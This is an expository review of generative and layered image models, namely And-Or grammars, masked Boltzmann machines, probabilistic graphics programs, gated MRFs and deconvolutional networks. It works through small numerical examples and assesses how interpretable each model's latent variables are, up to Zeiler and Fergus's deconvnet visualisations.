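Zhu and Mumford's grammar is an *And-Or graph*. An And-node stands for something that needs all its components, and an Or-node stands for a choice between alternatives. A clock might need a frame, numerals and hands. If the frame can be round or square, the numerals Arabic, Roman or absent, and the hands two or three, the graph describes 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 kinds of clock. An interpretation of an image, or *parse*, selects one option at each Or-node. If a round frame has probability 0.8, Arabic numerals 0.5 and two hands 0.6, the combination has a prior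 probability of 0.24. Further terms then adjust this probability for relations between parts, such as whether the hands meet in the middle of the frame.

The number of objects and parts varies from image to image, so an algorithm can't simply fill in a fixed list of variables. *Markov chain Monte Carlo* starts with some parse *z*, proposes a changed parse *z*′ (with an extra part, for instance), and accepts the change with probability

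min(1, [*p*(*x* | *z*′) *p*(*z*′) *q*(*z*′ → *z*)] / [*p*(*x* | *z*) *p*(*z*) *q*(*z* → *z*′)]),

where *q* is the probability of proposing a given change. Blind proposals rarely improve a complicated parse. Designers therefore use cues from the image, such as the output of a face detector, to suggest where to add what. Mansinghka, Kulkarni and colleagues (2013), in *Approximate Bayesian Image Interpretation using Generative Probabilistic Graphics Programs*, point out that this takes considerable engineering for each new problem.

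*Learning a Generative Model of Images by Factoring Appearance and Shape* (Le Roux, Heess and colleagues, 2011) described the model built by Zhu and his co-workers as one of the most comprehensive available, since it covered everything from textures to whole scenes. But the paper also noted that the model was so complex that learning it without labels seemed extremely difficult, and that training relied heavily on hand-labelled images. A person can read the resulting parse partly because people supplied its vocabulary along with the training data.

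### Learning shapes that are partly hidden

Le Roux and colleagues wanted to keep shape separate from appearance but learn both from unlabelled photographs. They began with a weakness of the restricted Boltzmann machine, which blurs edges when it has too few hidden units. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values but differ sharply across an edge, and such a machine gives the pixels on both sides an average value. To avoid this, it would need about as many hidden units as there are combinations of edge position and appearance.

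The *masked restricted Boltzmann machine* uses several layers, each with its own complete patch of colour. A mask variable for each pixel specifies which layer is visible there. Two different layers can supply the pixels on opposite sides of an edge, so neither has to represent the edge itself.

A second Boltzmann machine models the shapes. Each layer has a binary shape and a place in a front-to-back order. A layer is visible at a pixel only if its own shape is on at that pixel and the shapes of all layers in front are off. Where a layer is visible, the model treats the shapes of the layers behind it as unknown rather than absent. To infer the order of three layers, the algorithm tries all six possible orders. It uses the shape model to fill in the hidden parts of the shapes under each order, then compares the probabilities of the completed shapes. This step would choose between the masks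 (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 0) in the three-pixel image.

Le Roux and colleagues tested the shape model on 4,000 small masks, each showing a handwritten 3 overlapping a circle, a square or a triangle. None of the masks showed a digit or a shape on its own, but the model learned to generate each one separately. It also inferred the correct depth order more than 95% of the time, compared with 17% by chance.

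The researchers also trained the full model on 21,000 colour patches of natural images, each 16 by 16 pixels. Here they had no correct answers to compare with, so they checked whether patches sampled from the model had the same statistics as real ones. Edge filters occasionally respond very strongly to real patches. They also did so to samples from the masked model, but much less often to samples from a model without a mask. The researchers left out another standard measure, the probability that the model gives to unseen patches, because their estimates of it were unreliable.

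Layered models of still images depend heavily on knowing which shapes are plausible. Huang and Murphy (2015), in *Efficient Inference in Occlusion-Aware Generative Models of Images*, also used a learned shape prior to work out which object is in front without motion. Eslami, Heess and Winn (2012), in *The Shape Boltzmann Machine*, argued that a stronger shape model helps most where a boundary is unclear or the background resembles part of the object. They used a type of deep Boltzmann machine and required its samples to look realistic and to differ from the training shapes.

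A model can easily pass one test without the other. It can produce realistic samples by memorising its training silhouettes, or avoid copying them by producing random blobs. Passing both is good evidence that the model has learned what shapes of a given kind look like. But the tests apply to the shape model as a whole, and a hidden unit inside it need not correspond to a leg or a wheel. Likewise, the 384 hidden units in Le Roux and colleagues' shape model are named only as a group.

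### Scenes written as programs

Mansinghka and colleagues named every latent variable and trained almost nothing in advance. They wrote the prior as a short program that makes random choices about a scene, and used ordinary graphics software to render the scene. A general-purpose sampler then inferred those choices from an image.

Their first program reads CAPTCHAs, the distorted text that websites use to tell people from software. For each of up to ten characters, it chooses whether the character is present, which letter or digit it is, and its position, size and rotation. On more than 40 images, some from real websites and some synthetic, the program detected 70.6% of the characters, compared with 37.7% for Tesseract, a standard text-recognition system. This mainly shows that the images were difficult, since Tesseract was not a specialised CAPTCHA reader.

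The second program finds roads in photographs taken from a car. It chooses the width of the road, the size of the lanes and their position relative to the camera, renders the result in three dimensions and compares it with typical colours for road, lane and roadside. In a test on 80 frames, it separated lane from non-lane pixels with 74.6% accuracy when using colour models from ten training images. An existing system, which required a rough initial segmentation and detailed information about the camera, reached 68.3%. The program's accuracy was only 64.6% with the best single colour model, so its advantage depended on using several colour models.

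Each program needed fewer than 20 lines of probabilistic code. Anyone who can read the code knows what the variables are supposed to represent, but inference may still assign them the wrong values.

### Whether the variables keep their meaning

The strongest evidence on this point is a control that Le Roux and colleagues ran in their digit experiment. They trained a second model with the same number of layers but no depth order, so the shapes in all layers competed directly for each pixel. With 20 hidden units per layer, it produced deformed digits. With 70, it produced convincing pictures, but no single layer contained a whole shape. In one sample that showed no 3, a 3 appeared in all three layers, but its positive and negative contributions cancelled out. Principal components of faces have the same problem.

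The larger control might have seemed successful from its samples alone, so Le Roux and colleagues also compared pairs of images that differed only in whether the digit or the other shape was in front. This tests what a variable means more directly than looking at samples does, because a variable that describes shape should have the same value in both images. The shape variables changed considerably less in the model with a depth order.

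Results on photographs were less clear. Le Roux and colleagues covered a street scene with 1,218 overlapping patch models, which mostly placed the letters on signs in front of a plain background. But for the "x" and "c" of one word, the model put a light grey layer with a letter-shaped hole in front of a black one. Both orders render the image equally well, as with the two masks in the three-pixel image. The researchers didn't count how often the model reversed the layers in this way.

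Some variables also have names too broad to determine what they will represent. In their 1999 paper, Frey and Jojic wanted clusters of face images to capture poses and expressions. In the 2003 experiments, they trained a model with four clusters on a 200-frame video of two people walking outdoors. Each person ended up with two clusters, which differed in lighting for one person and in whether a jacket was worn for the other. The model had removed position, as intended, but someone still had to look at the four prototypes to learn what else distinguished them.

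### When the assumed structure is wrong

Frey and Jojic modeled their microscope images as differing only by shifts. The model was inaccurate, because the microscope combined several deformed images into one and the deformations may have varied across the picture. The method still recovered a clearer picture than simple averaging did.

The masked model was worse affected. It could not represent gradual shading, so it had difficulty segmenting patches that contained any. It also tended to use all its layers, so with three layers it often divided a two-region patch into three. Neither error can be detected from the names of the variables, because a spurious third region has a shape and an appearance like any other. The further assumption that neighbouring patches are independent hardly affected inference, because the photograph itself kept the patches consistent, but it made the generated pictures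 look like random patchwork.

An error can be easier to repair when the model's assumptions have names. The CAPTCHA program originally had no variable for rotation, but one website used rotated letters. Adding the variable took one line of code. A model's uncertainty may also be a sign that something is wrong. Mansinghka and colleagues applied the road program to a junction, which it could not represent because its model had only a single straight road. The sampler returned very different roads, whereas its answers for an ordinary frame agreed more closely. This evidence is encouraging but anecdotal, since nobody measured how often widely varying answers coincide with a violated assumption.

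### What inference costs

In the microscope experiment, one object had 7,840 possible positions. Two objects on the same grid have about 61 million combinations of positions, and three about 480 billion. Titsias and Williams note in *Sequential Learning of Layered Models from Video* that exact computation in Jojic and Frey's sprite model grows exponentially with the number of objects.

Modelling even one object takes a lot of computation if the list of transformations is long, and this was the main criticism of the original clustering method. Frey and Jojic (2001), in *Fast, Large-Scale Transformation-Invariant Clustering*, reduced the computation with the fast Fourier transform and *variational inference*. The Fourier transform compares an image with all shifted copies of a prototype at once. For a 320-by-240 image, this takes a few million multiplications, compared with about 5.9 billion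 for direct comparison. Variational inference replaces the exact posterior with a simpler distribution that is quicker to compute. Using a variational method, Jojic and Frey processed one 320-by-240 video frame per second. Allan, Titsias and Williams, in *Fast Learning of Sprites using Invariant Features*, reduced the search further by matching distinctive image features between frames and clustering their motions.

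The masked model was also slow to train. Le Roux and colleagues, using unoptimised code on one processor core, took three and a half days to train a preliminary version of the patch-sized shape model and about two weeks to train it within the full model. The version for larger images took about three weeks to train on 1,000 images of only 80 by 80 pixels. Their patch model tried every depth order, which was feasible only for up to four layers. *Weakly Supervised Learning of Foreground-Background Segmentation using Masked RBMs* (Heess, Le Roux and Winn, 2011) addressed a simpler task, separating only a foreground object from its background.

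Sampling has a different weakness: it can get stuck. Mansinghka and colleagues' sampler changes one variable at a time and draws the new value from the prior. The prior terms then cancel in the acceptance formula. If *E* is the total squared difference between the rendering and the image, and *E*′ is the difference after the change, the probability of accepting the change is

min(1, exp((*E* − *E*′) / 2σ²)),

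where σ is the tolerance of the comparison. Correcting a misread letter may require moving it first, which can temporarily make the match worse. If a move raises the squared difference by 200, the sampler accepts it with probability e⁻¹⁰⁰ when σ is 1, so practically never, but with probability 0.37 when σ is 10. Mansinghka and colleagues made the tolerance and the amount of blur latent variables too. Without this flexibility, their sampler repeatedly settled on wrong readings. These extra variables describe no part of the scene and serve mainly to make inference work.

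### Describing pixels instead of objects

*Modeling Natural Images Using Gated MRFs*, a 2013 paper by Ranzato, Mnih and colleagues, assigns roles to latent variables without mentioning objects at all. A *Markov random field* is a probability model that specifies how variables, here mostly pixels, depend on one another. In the *gated* version, one group of hidden units, the mean units, helps determine how bright each pixel should be. Another group, the precision units, determines which pixels should have similar values. Given both groups, the image *x* is Gaussian:

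*p*(*x* | *h*ᵐ, *h*ᵖ) = N(*x*; Σ(*Wh*ᵐ + *b*), Σ), with Σ⁻¹ = *C* diag(*Ph*ᵖ) *C*ᵀ + *I*.

The mean units *h*ᵐ contribute brightness through the weights *W* and the bias *b*. The precision units *h*ᵖ change the covariance Σ through the learned weights *C* and *P*, and *I* is the identity matrix. Most precision units are on by default, which keeps neighbouring pixels similar. An edge switches some of them off, so the pixels on either side of it can differ.

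Suppose a model has two pixels and one precision unit that penalises their difference with a strength of 10, so that Σ⁻¹ = *I* + 10(1, −1)ᵀ(1, −1), and the mean units and the bias together supply (4, 0). With the precision unit off, Σ is the identity and the expected image is (4, 0), a sharp edge. With the unit on, the average stays at 2 but the difference shrinks by a factor of 21, so the expected image is about (2.1, 1.9). Ranzato and colleagues showed the same effect on a photographic patch. They replaced the mean units' contribution with a few crude blobs of light and dark, and the precision units spread each blob over the appropriate region.

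The roles are clear, but they do not divide the image into things a person would name. The model has no variable for the number of objects or for which one is in front, and it can represent the boundary of a face and a stripe on a shirt in the same way. Giving up these distinctions makes inference much faster. In the version with on/off units, a simple formula gives the state of each unit from the pixels, and the algorithm can compute them all without iteration. Ranzato and colleagues could then stack further layers to form a deep belief network, and use its hidden units as features for recognising scenes, objects and facial expressions.

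They also considered a version in which the mean units directly specified the average image, so each unit's weights would form a picture of its contribution. They acknowledged that its parameters would be "much easier to interpret", but rejected it because the two groups of units would depend on each other. Inferring their states would then require a long iterative procedure. In the version they chose, a mean unit's contribution passes through Σ, so the same weights can produce an edge in one image and an almost uniform patch in another.

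## Deconvolutional networks as generative models of images, 2010 to 2011

Each latent variable in a deconvolutional network adds a specific pattern to the image, as in sparse coding, though the variables have no names. Zeiler, Krishnan and colleagues introduced the model in *Deconvolutional Networks* (2010) to learn features more complex than edges from unlabelled photographs. They argued that many existing feature detectors pool the edges within a region, which destroys information about where edges cross or run parallel.

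### An image as a sum of feature maps

The model describes a greyscale image *x* as

*x* ≈ Σₖ *f*ₖ ∗ *z*ₖ,

where ∗ is convolution, the *f*ₖ are learned filters and the *z*ₖ are feature maps. All images share the filters, but each image has its own feature maps. A classifier computes feature maps from the image, whereas here the feature maps come first and the image is the result. A value of 3 at one position in *z*ₖ adds three times filter *k* to the image at that position.

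Olshausen and Field coded each small patch separately, whereas this model codes the whole image at once. With nine filters of 7 by 7 pixels, a 100-by-100 image has nine feature maps of 106 by 106 values, about ten times as many values as pixels. Countless sets of maps could reproduce the image, so the model prefers sparse ones. It minimises

*C* = (λ/2) ‖Σₖ *f*ₖ ∗ *z*ₖ − *x*‖² + Σₖ |*z*ₖ|₁,

where the first term contains the squared error summed over all pixels and |*z*ₖ|₁ is the sum of the absolute values in a map. Since λ multiplies the error here, a larger λ makes the maps less sparse. In Olshausen and Field's formula it had the opposite effect.

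A second layer treats the first layer's feature maps as an image with many channels and decomposes it in the same way. The path from feature maps down to pixels has no ReLU or pooling, so we can multiply the filters together and draw exactly what a third-layer feature adds to an image. ReLU and pooling prevent us from doing this in a classifier. With 7-by-7 filters, the feature adds a patch 19 pixels wide, which is the same for every image. But the patch doesn't show which images activate the feature, because the path from pixels up to features is not a simple convolution.

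### Inference without an encoder

Unlike deep belief networks and auto-encoders, the model has no encoder to compute its features in a quick upward pass. Zeiler and colleagues left it out because different features can reconstruct the same pixels, and a simple encoder is bad at choosing among them.

Take a row of four pixels, (0, 1, 1, 0), and a single filter, (1, 1). If an encoder uses the filter's own weights, as a restricted Boltzmann machine does, its weighted sums at the three positions are 1, 2 and 1. The outer positions respond because the filter overlaps one bright pixel at each. Using these sums as the feature map gives (1, 3, 3, 1), a poor copy of the row. A single 1 in the middle position reproduces the row exactly, so the neighbouring positions can be 0. Minimising *C* gives nearly this feature map. With λ = 10, the values are 0, 0.95 and 0, because the sparsity penalty lowers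 the middle value from 1 to 0.95.

Zeiler and colleagues hoped that exact inference would lead to better features than an encoder's approximation, but the evidence for this is thin. In *Learning Convolutional Feature Hierarchies for Visual Recognition* (2010), Kavukcuoglu, Sermanet and colleagues also applied sparse coding to large image windows, but trained a fast encoder alongside the decoder. Their filters included corner, cross and grating detectors too. The variety of filters therefore seems to come from coding large regions together, and an encoder doesn't prevent it.

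Exact inference was also difficult to carry out. Changing one value in a feature map affects distant values through the overlapping filters, and ordinary gradient descent stalled. The researchers therefore gave every feature value *z* a partner ω and minimised

(λ/2) ‖Σₖ *f*ₖ ∗ *z*ₖ − *x*‖² + (β/2) Σₖ ‖*z*ₖ − ωₖ‖² + Σₖ |ωₖ|₁.

The sparsity penalty now applies only to ω, and the term with β pulls *z* and ω together. The algorithm alternates between two easier problems. With *z* fixed, each ω has the solution

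ω = sign(*z*) max(|*z*| − 1/β, 0),

which moves *z* towards zero by 1/β and stops at zero. With ω fixed, the best *z* is the solution of a large system of linear equations. In the experiments β started at 1 and increased sixfold each round up to a limit of 100,000, which amounts to seven rounds. In the first round, any *z* smaller than 1 in size gets a partner of 0. By the last round, β is so large that *z* and ω must be almost equal. To learn the filters, the algorithm alternates this procedure with small changes to the filters that reduce the cost.

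The name "deconvolutional" comes from this inference problem. A deconvolutional network starts with an ordinary photograph, learns its own filters and recovers a set of feature maps. Deblurring software, by contrast, starts with a blurred photograph and tries to undo the convolution that blurred it, to produce a sharper one. The equations are similar enough that Zeiler and colleagues could borrow the method with partner variables from work on deblurring. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus reused the name for a probe of trained classifiers that neither learns nor infers anything.

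### Marr's tokens

Zeiler and colleagues trained one three-layer model on pictures of fruit and vegetables and another on city scenes. Both models had 9 feature maps in the first layer, 45 in the second and 150 in the third. They fixed the connections between layers in advance. Of the second-layer maps, 36 drew on a pair of first-layer maps and nine drew on only one. Each third-layer map drew on two second-layer maps chosen at random.

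The first layer learned oriented edges, mostly vertical and horizontal ones in the city model. The second layer learned corners, T-junctions, curves and spots with a contrasting surround. The third layer was more varied, with gratings, blobs, boxes and groups of parallel or converging lines.

Some of these third-layer features closely resembled the *tokens* in David Marr's theory of vision. Marr had proposed that an intermediate stage of vision groups edges into small local configurations, and he drew idealised examples in his 1982 book *Vision*. Zeiler and colleagues printed his drawings beside some of their filters.

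Resemblance to Marr's tokens is a weaker criterion than resemblance to simple cells, because the tokens were a theorist's drawings, while Olshausen and Field could compare their filters with physiologists' measurements. Zeiler and colleagues did not count how many of the 150 filters matched a token. The fixed connections may also have contributed to the match, since they limited each third-layer feature to at most four of the nine first-layer filters. A feature made from so few kinds of edge is quite likely to look like a simple arrangement of lines.

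The comparison with patch-based sparse coding is better evidence because it shows what another method learns from the same photographs. Zeiler and colleagues used existing software to learn 100 patch features, arranged the resulting codes in a map over the image, and ran the software again on this map. The second layer learned larger versions of the first layer's edges but none of the varied junctions that the deconvolutional network had found. The researchers attributed this to unstable codes. The patch method codes each window separately, so moving the window slightly across an edge can change the whole code, and a second layer can't find stable combinations in the resulting map. In the convolutional model, the feature maps change smoothly with position.

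### Denoising and recognition

Zeiler and colleagues also tested whether the features were useful for removing noise. They added noise to an image until its signal-to-noise ratio was 13.84 decibels. Reconstructing the image from the first layer raised the ratio to 16.31 decibels, and using the second layer raised it to 18.01. In total, this cut the noise power relative to the signal by a factor of about 2.6. The improvement fits the idea that the second layer represents structure found in photographs but not in noise. However, the result is for one image, with no comparison to specialised denoising software.

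They tested the filters learned from the fruit and city pictures on Caltech-101, a set of photographs of 101 kinds of object. They trained a standard classifier, *spatial pyramid matching*, on 30 labelled images per category. It counts the types of local feature in successively smaller regions of an image. Its accuracy was 65.8% with first-layer features, 65.5% with second-layer features and 66.9% with both. It reached 64.6% with SIFT, a hand-designed description of local edges, and 65.4% with Lee and colleagues' convolutional deep belief network.

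The margins of error were about one percentage point, so these results barely distinguish the methods, and they show almost no benefit from the second layer. The tested network also had fewer maps than the one with the Marr-like features, and the reported accuracies do not include a third layer, so the test did not measure whether the most interpretable features help recognition.

### Pooling with switches

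The 2010 model learned combinations of edges but not parts of objects. *Adaptive Deconvolutional Networks for Mid and High Level Feature Learning* (Zeiler, Taylor and Fergus, 2011) gave two reasons why higher layers are hard to learn. First, large structures vary more than edges do, and a model that stored every possible shape of a T-junction would need an enormous number of features. Second, each layer learned to reconstruct only the layer below it. Training discarded the pixels after the first layer, so errors could accumulate from layer to layer.

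The adaptive version adds max pooling after each layer. Each pooling region covers 3 by 3 positions across two or three neighbouring feature maps. The model keeps the value with the largest magnitude, including its sign, and records its position and feature map in a switch. *Unpooling* puts the value back in that place and sets the rest of the region to zero.

Every layer now learns to reconstruct the pixels. From the feature maps *z*₃ of a third layer, for example, the reconstruction is

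*x̂* = *F*₁ *U*₁ *F*₂ *U*₂ *F*₃ *z*₃ = *R*₃ *z*₃.

Reading from right to left, *F*₃ convolves the maps with the third-layer filters and adds up the results, *U*₂ unpools them using the second layer's switches, and so on down to the image. The cost for layer *l* is the same as before, with *R*ₗ*z*ₗ as the reconstruction:

*C*ₗ = (λₗ/2) ‖*R*ₗ*z*ₗ − *x*‖² + |*z*ₗ|₁.

Max pooling is nonlinear unless its switches are fixed. Without fixed switches, it reduces (3, 1) to 3 and (1, 5) to 5, but their sum, (4, 6), to 6 instead of 8. With the switch fixed at the second position, the results are 1, 5 and 6, and 1 + 5 = 6. Unpooling with that switch turns any number *p* into (0, *p*), which is also linear. With all the switches fixed, every step of *R*ₗ is linear, so *R*ₗ is linear too. The picture from several activations is then the sum of the pictures from each one alone. A different image has different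 switches, so its *R*ₗ is a different matrix.

In an earlier technical report, *Learning Image Decompositions with Hierarchical Sparse Coding*, Zeiler and Fergus (2010) trained a version without the direct connection to the pixels, in which each layer reconstructed only the layer below. Even its third-layer filters remained simple, and they reconstructed images poorly. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that complex filters require the connection to the pixels. Yet the original 2010 model had learned boxes and junctions without that connection. One difference is that the new model connects every map to every pooled map below, whereas the original forced most second-layer features to combine two filters. These hand-picked connections may partly explain how the original learned complex features without a direct connection to the pixels.

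### One step of inference

The adaptive model has a simpler inference procedure, based on the existing algorithm ISTA. To illustrate one iteration, suppose the row of pixels is (0, 1, 1, 0), the filter is (1, 1), the feature map is 0 at all three positions, λ is 10 and the step size η is 0.02.

1. The model reconstructs the row from the feature map. The result is (0, 0, 0, 0), so the error, reconstruction minus image, is (0, −1, −1, 0).
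2. It passes this error upwards through the filter, which gives −1, −2 and −1 at the three positions.
3. It subtracts λη = 0.2 times these numbers from the feature map, which becomes 0.2, 0.4, 0.2.
4. It moves each value towards zero by η, leaving 0.18, 0.38, 0.18.
5. It pools the three positions. The largest value is 0.38, so the switch points to the middle. Unpooling then gives 0, 0.38, 0.

The next iteration raises the middle value to 0.608. After ten iterations, the number the researchers used for each layer, it reaches 0.944, close to the best value of 0.95. In a higher layer, step 1 reconstructs the pixels through the filters and switches of the layers below, and step 2 sends the error back up the same way. Both operations are linear because the lower switches stay fixed. The shrinkage in step 4 and the choice of switches in step 5 make the model as a whole nonlinear.

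### Four layers trained on Caltech-101

Zeiler's doctoral thesis, *Hierarchical Convolutional Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2014), describes the resulting four-layer model, which has 15, 50, 100 and 150 feature maps from the first layer to the fourth. Its training set was 3,060 greyscale Caltech-101 images of 150 by 150 pixels, without their labels. Training took about five hours on one processor, compared with about 48 hours for the version in the technical report, which still used partner variables. The receptive fields are 7, 21, 63 and 189 pixels wide, so a fourth-layer feature can depend on the whole image.

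To display a feature, Zeiler and colleagues found its strongest activation in the training set and projected it down to the pixels, using the switches of the image in which it occurred. The first layer showed edges, the second junctions and curves, the third more complex compositions, and the fourth fairly complete objects. For selected features, they displayed the 25 strongest activations. One second-layer feature produced a T-junction whose bar shifted from picture to picture as the switches changed.

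They could not give the fourth-layer activations directly to a classifier, because the same activation can stand for different patterns in two images with different switches. They took the 50 strongest fourth-layer activations in an image, projected each one down to the first layer's feature maps, and gave the classifier these reconstructed maps. The thesis reports the following accuracies for Caltech-101 and for Caltech-256, a harder collection with more categories. The last row shows the same type of classifier with SIFT.

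| Features given to the classifier | Caltech-101 | Caltech-256 |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | 67.8 ± 1.2% | 31.2 ± 1.0% |
| Fourth layer, projected to the first | 69.8 ± 1.2% | 30.1 ± 0.9% |
| Both | 71.0 ± 1.0% | 33.2 ± 0.8% |
| SIFT | 64.6 ± 0.7% | 29.5 ± 0.5% |

Combining the layers helped on both collections. The fourth layer alone was two points better than the first on Caltech-101 but about one point worse on Caltech-256, which is weak evidence that it describes objects better. The second row also doesn't measure the fourth layer in isolation, because the projected maps still consist of edges and the image's own switches determine where those edges go. In effect, the fourth layer selects and groups first-layer features. Zeiler and colleagues observed that the projections reconstructed objects better than their backgrounds, which may explain why this selection would help.

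The filters were not specific to the images they were trained on. Filters trained on Caltech-256 gave 70.5% accuracy on Caltech-101, and filters trained on Caltech-101 gave 33.9% on Caltech-256. Both results are within the margin of error of the originals. This is good evidence that the model generalises, and it makes it less likely that a fourth-layer filter stores the particular object visible in its picture.

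### How much of a picture comes from the switches

Zeiler and colleagues tested the switches by altering them. They reconstructed images from the 25 strongest activations of the second, third or fourth layer, and gave the resulting first-layer features to the classifier. In some versions, they kept each switch's choice of feature map but discarded the position, and either spread the value over the region or put it in the centre. In others, they also discarded the choice of map.

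The reconstructions were sharp with the original switches. Spreading the values blurred the reconstructions, and placing the values in the centre made the edges jitter. Both changes lowered recognition accuracy. Discarding the choice of map severely distorted the objects and lowered accuracy much further.

The activations and filters alone are therefore not enough to produce a recognisable picture. Zeiler describes location variables like these as storing "where" and the features as storing "what", but switches that also choose between feature maps store some of the "what" too. If a pooling region covers a map for vertical edges and a map for horizontal ones, the switch determines which kind of edge to draw. In the experiment, this choice was the more important part of the switch.

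With the layer sizes given in the thesis, a full reconstruction from the fourth layer uses 27,570 switches (13,520 in the first layer, 10,000 in the second and 4,050 in the third) for an image of 22,500 pixels. Each switch selects among 18 or 27 places, though some carry no information because nothing was active in their region. A single fourth-layer activation uses fewer switches, but it still spreads over up to 2,450 pooled values in the third layer, and a switch taken from the image sets the position of each one.

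A figure by Zeiler and colleagues shows projections of single activations from one fourth-layer feature map, taken from photographs of faces, cougars, a sunflower and a schooner. The projections look quite different. The fourth-layer filter is the same each time, so apart from the activation's strength, sign and position, every difference comes from the switches. The researchers presented this as a strength because it lets one feature adapt to many shapes. But someone who saw only the projection from a face might reasonably mistake the feature for a face detector.

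Altering the switches shows that they are necessary, but not how much of an image they could reproduce without the right activations. A control experiment could test this by keeping an image's switches and replacing its activations with those of another image or with random numbers. If a face still appeared, the reconstruction would be evidence about the photograph rather than the feature. Zeiler and colleagues did not include this control.

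Their display method therefore lacks a useful property of the 2010 model, in which every feature had one fixed picture of what it adds to an image. In the adaptive model, a feature's picture changes with the configuration of the switches below it. Showing 25 activations instead of one helps, because whatever the pictures have in common is more likely to come from the feature than from the switches. But those 25 are the strongest responses in the training set, and the images that produce them may resemble one another and have similar switches.

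### Less sparsity, better recognition

Both models used sparsity to make features group edges into larger structures. Zeiler and colleagues also tested whether sparse maps were best for recognition. They kept the trained filters fixed and changed λ only during inference. Increasing λ made the maps less sparse and improved both the reconstructions and accuracy on Caltech-101. Accuracy peaked at about three times the training value of λ, beyond which inference became unstable. For the results in the paper's table, they used twice the training value.

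Sparsity could plausibly help during learning and hurt afterwards. During learning, the penalty discourages representing an image with many unrelated features. Once the filters are learned, the same penalty removes weak activations that still carry information useful to a classifier.

Raising λ also makes the inference steps larger, because step 3 of the procedure multiplies the correction by λη. In the four-pixel example, raising λ from 10 to 20 moves the best value from 0.95 to 0.975 and brings the algorithm closer to it in ten iterations. When λ exceeds 50, each correction overshoots by more than the error it was meant to remove, and the values diverge. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from more complete inference rather than reduced sparsity. Running inference to convergence at each setting would separate the two effects.

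The setting that gave the best recognition would not have made the model easiest to interpret. A sparse code represents an image with few activations, so a person can look at the picture of each one and account for most of what the model represents. With a less sparse code, there are more pictures to inspect, and each covers a smaller share of the image.

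## The deconvnet as a probe of a trained classifier, 2013

The adaptive deconvolutional network could show any of its activations in pixels because its filters and switches formed a path from every layer back to the image. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) built the same kind of path, which they called a *deconvnet*, for a classifier they had trained on ImageNet. The deconvnet shows which pattern in a photograph activated a unit. It needs no training because it applies the classifier's own filters in reverse. The paper went through several preprint versions before it appeared at the European Conference on Computer Vision (ECCV) in 2014, and the changes affect how much credit the pictures deserve.

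### From one activation to pixels

Zeiler and Fergus pass a photograph through the classifier and store the switches, an idea they took from the 2011 model. They choose one activation and set all the others in its layer to zero. Three steps then lead to the layer below, and they repeat these until they reach the pixels:

1. *Unpooling* puts each value back where its switch points. Layers without pooling skip this step.
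2. *Rectification* applies ReLU.
3. *Filtering* applies the transposed filters, which replace each number with a copy of the filter multiplied by it and add up overlapping copies.

The table uses a row of five pixels, (0, 3, 1, 0, 2), and the filter (1, −1), which subtracts each pixel from the one to its left. The middle column runs from top to bottom, and the right-hand column runs from bottom to top.

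| | Up through the classifier | Back down through the deconvnet |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | (0, 3, 1, 0, 2) | (0, 2, −2, 0, 0) |
| Filter responses | (−3, 2, 1, −2) | (0, 2, 0, 0) |
| After ReLU | (0, 2, 1, 0) | (0, 2, 0, 0) |
| After pooling in pairs | (2, 1) | (2, 0) |

The first pooled value is 2, and its switch records the second position. Setting the other pooled value to zero gives (2, 0), and unpooling gives (0, 2, 0, 0). Rectification changes nothing because no value is negative. The transposed filter then adds 2 × (1, −1) at the second and third pixels.

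The result is the filter, scaled by the activation and placed at the position the switch recorded. The original pixels there were 3 and 1, so the projection correctly shows that the left one was brighter. It doesn't show how bright either was, since pixels of 53 and 51 would have produced the same projection.

Rectification starts to matter in the second layer. Suppose a unit there subtracts the second pooled value from the first, so its activation is 2 − 1 = 1. The transposed weights turn this into (1, −1), unpooling gives (0, 1, −1, 0), and rectification sets the −1 to zero. The final picture is (0, 1, −1, 0, 0), which contains only the drop in brightness that excited the unit, from the second pixel to the third. It omits the drop from the third pixel to the fourth, which inhibited the unit by reducing its activation from 2 to 1.

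Zeiler and Fergus justify setting negative values to zero on the grounds that the classifier's feature maps are never negative after ReLU, so a valid reconstruction of them should not be negative either. That is a reason to want non-negative maps, but it doesn't show that removing the negative values produces the right ones. The deconvnet also doesn't account for the classifier's contrast normalisation, which rescales responses across feature maps.

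The classifier's filters, unlike those of the 2011 model, did not learn to reconstruct photographs. Much of a projection's resemblance to the input photograph may therefore come from the switches.

Zeiler had already tested this on a smaller classifier with three convolutional layers. Its pooling picked a position at random in each region, favoring stronger activations. When he projected the third-layer activations for a photograph of a horse using these positions, much of the image's structure survived. When he chose the positions with equal probability instead, almost all of it disappeared, especially if he did so in the lower layers. Good switches are therefore necessary for a classifier too. Like the 2011 study, this test lacks the reverse control, which would combine the right switches with the wrong activations.

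### The nine strongest activations

For their main display, Zeiler and Fergus randomly selected feature maps from layers 2 to 5. They found each map's nine strongest activations in ImageNet's validation images, which the network had not trained on. They projected each activation back to pixels separately and showed the result beside the image patch it came from. The map responds strongly despite any differences among the nine patches, such as the angle of a head.

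Layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours. Layer 3 grouped similar textures, such as meshes or printed text. Many features in layer 4 seemed specific to certain kinds of object, with maps for dog faces and for birds' legs. Layer 5 showed whole objects, such as keyboards and dogs, in varied poses.

The researchers chose these labels themselves and did not ask anyone else to name what the maps showed, as later researchers would. They selected the maps at random, which guards against the suspicion that they printed only the best ones, but they did not count how many of the maps on the page had a clear subject.

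Printing patches and projections side by side was most useful for one map in layer 5. Its nine patches appear to have little in common because their foreground objects differ, but the projections show grass in the background of each patch. Someone who saw only the patches would probably have looked for a common object and either given up or wrongly concluded that there was one.

A reader can easily infer from the display that this map responds to grass, but the display does not test that hypothesis. One could erase the grass from the nine photographs and see whether the activation falls, or check whether lawns without animals activate the map as strongly. Zeiler and Fergus report neither experiment for this map.

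It also conflicts with Zeiler and Fergus's claim in the preprint that the projections reconstruct little of the background because the background is irrelevant to predicting the class. A network that devotes a feature to grass evidently makes some use of the background. The explanation was also weak because a projection from a unit that responds to dog faces will leave out the background whatever the rest of the network does with it. The claim does not appear in the ECCV version.

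Nine activations are also a tiny sample. A map in layer 5 has 13 by 13 positions, so 50,000 validation images produce about 8.5 million values, and the nine shown are roughly one in a million. A map whose strongest responses are all to keyboards might respond more weakly, but far more often, to piano keys and window blinds, and the classifier uses those weaker responses too.

### Watching features develop

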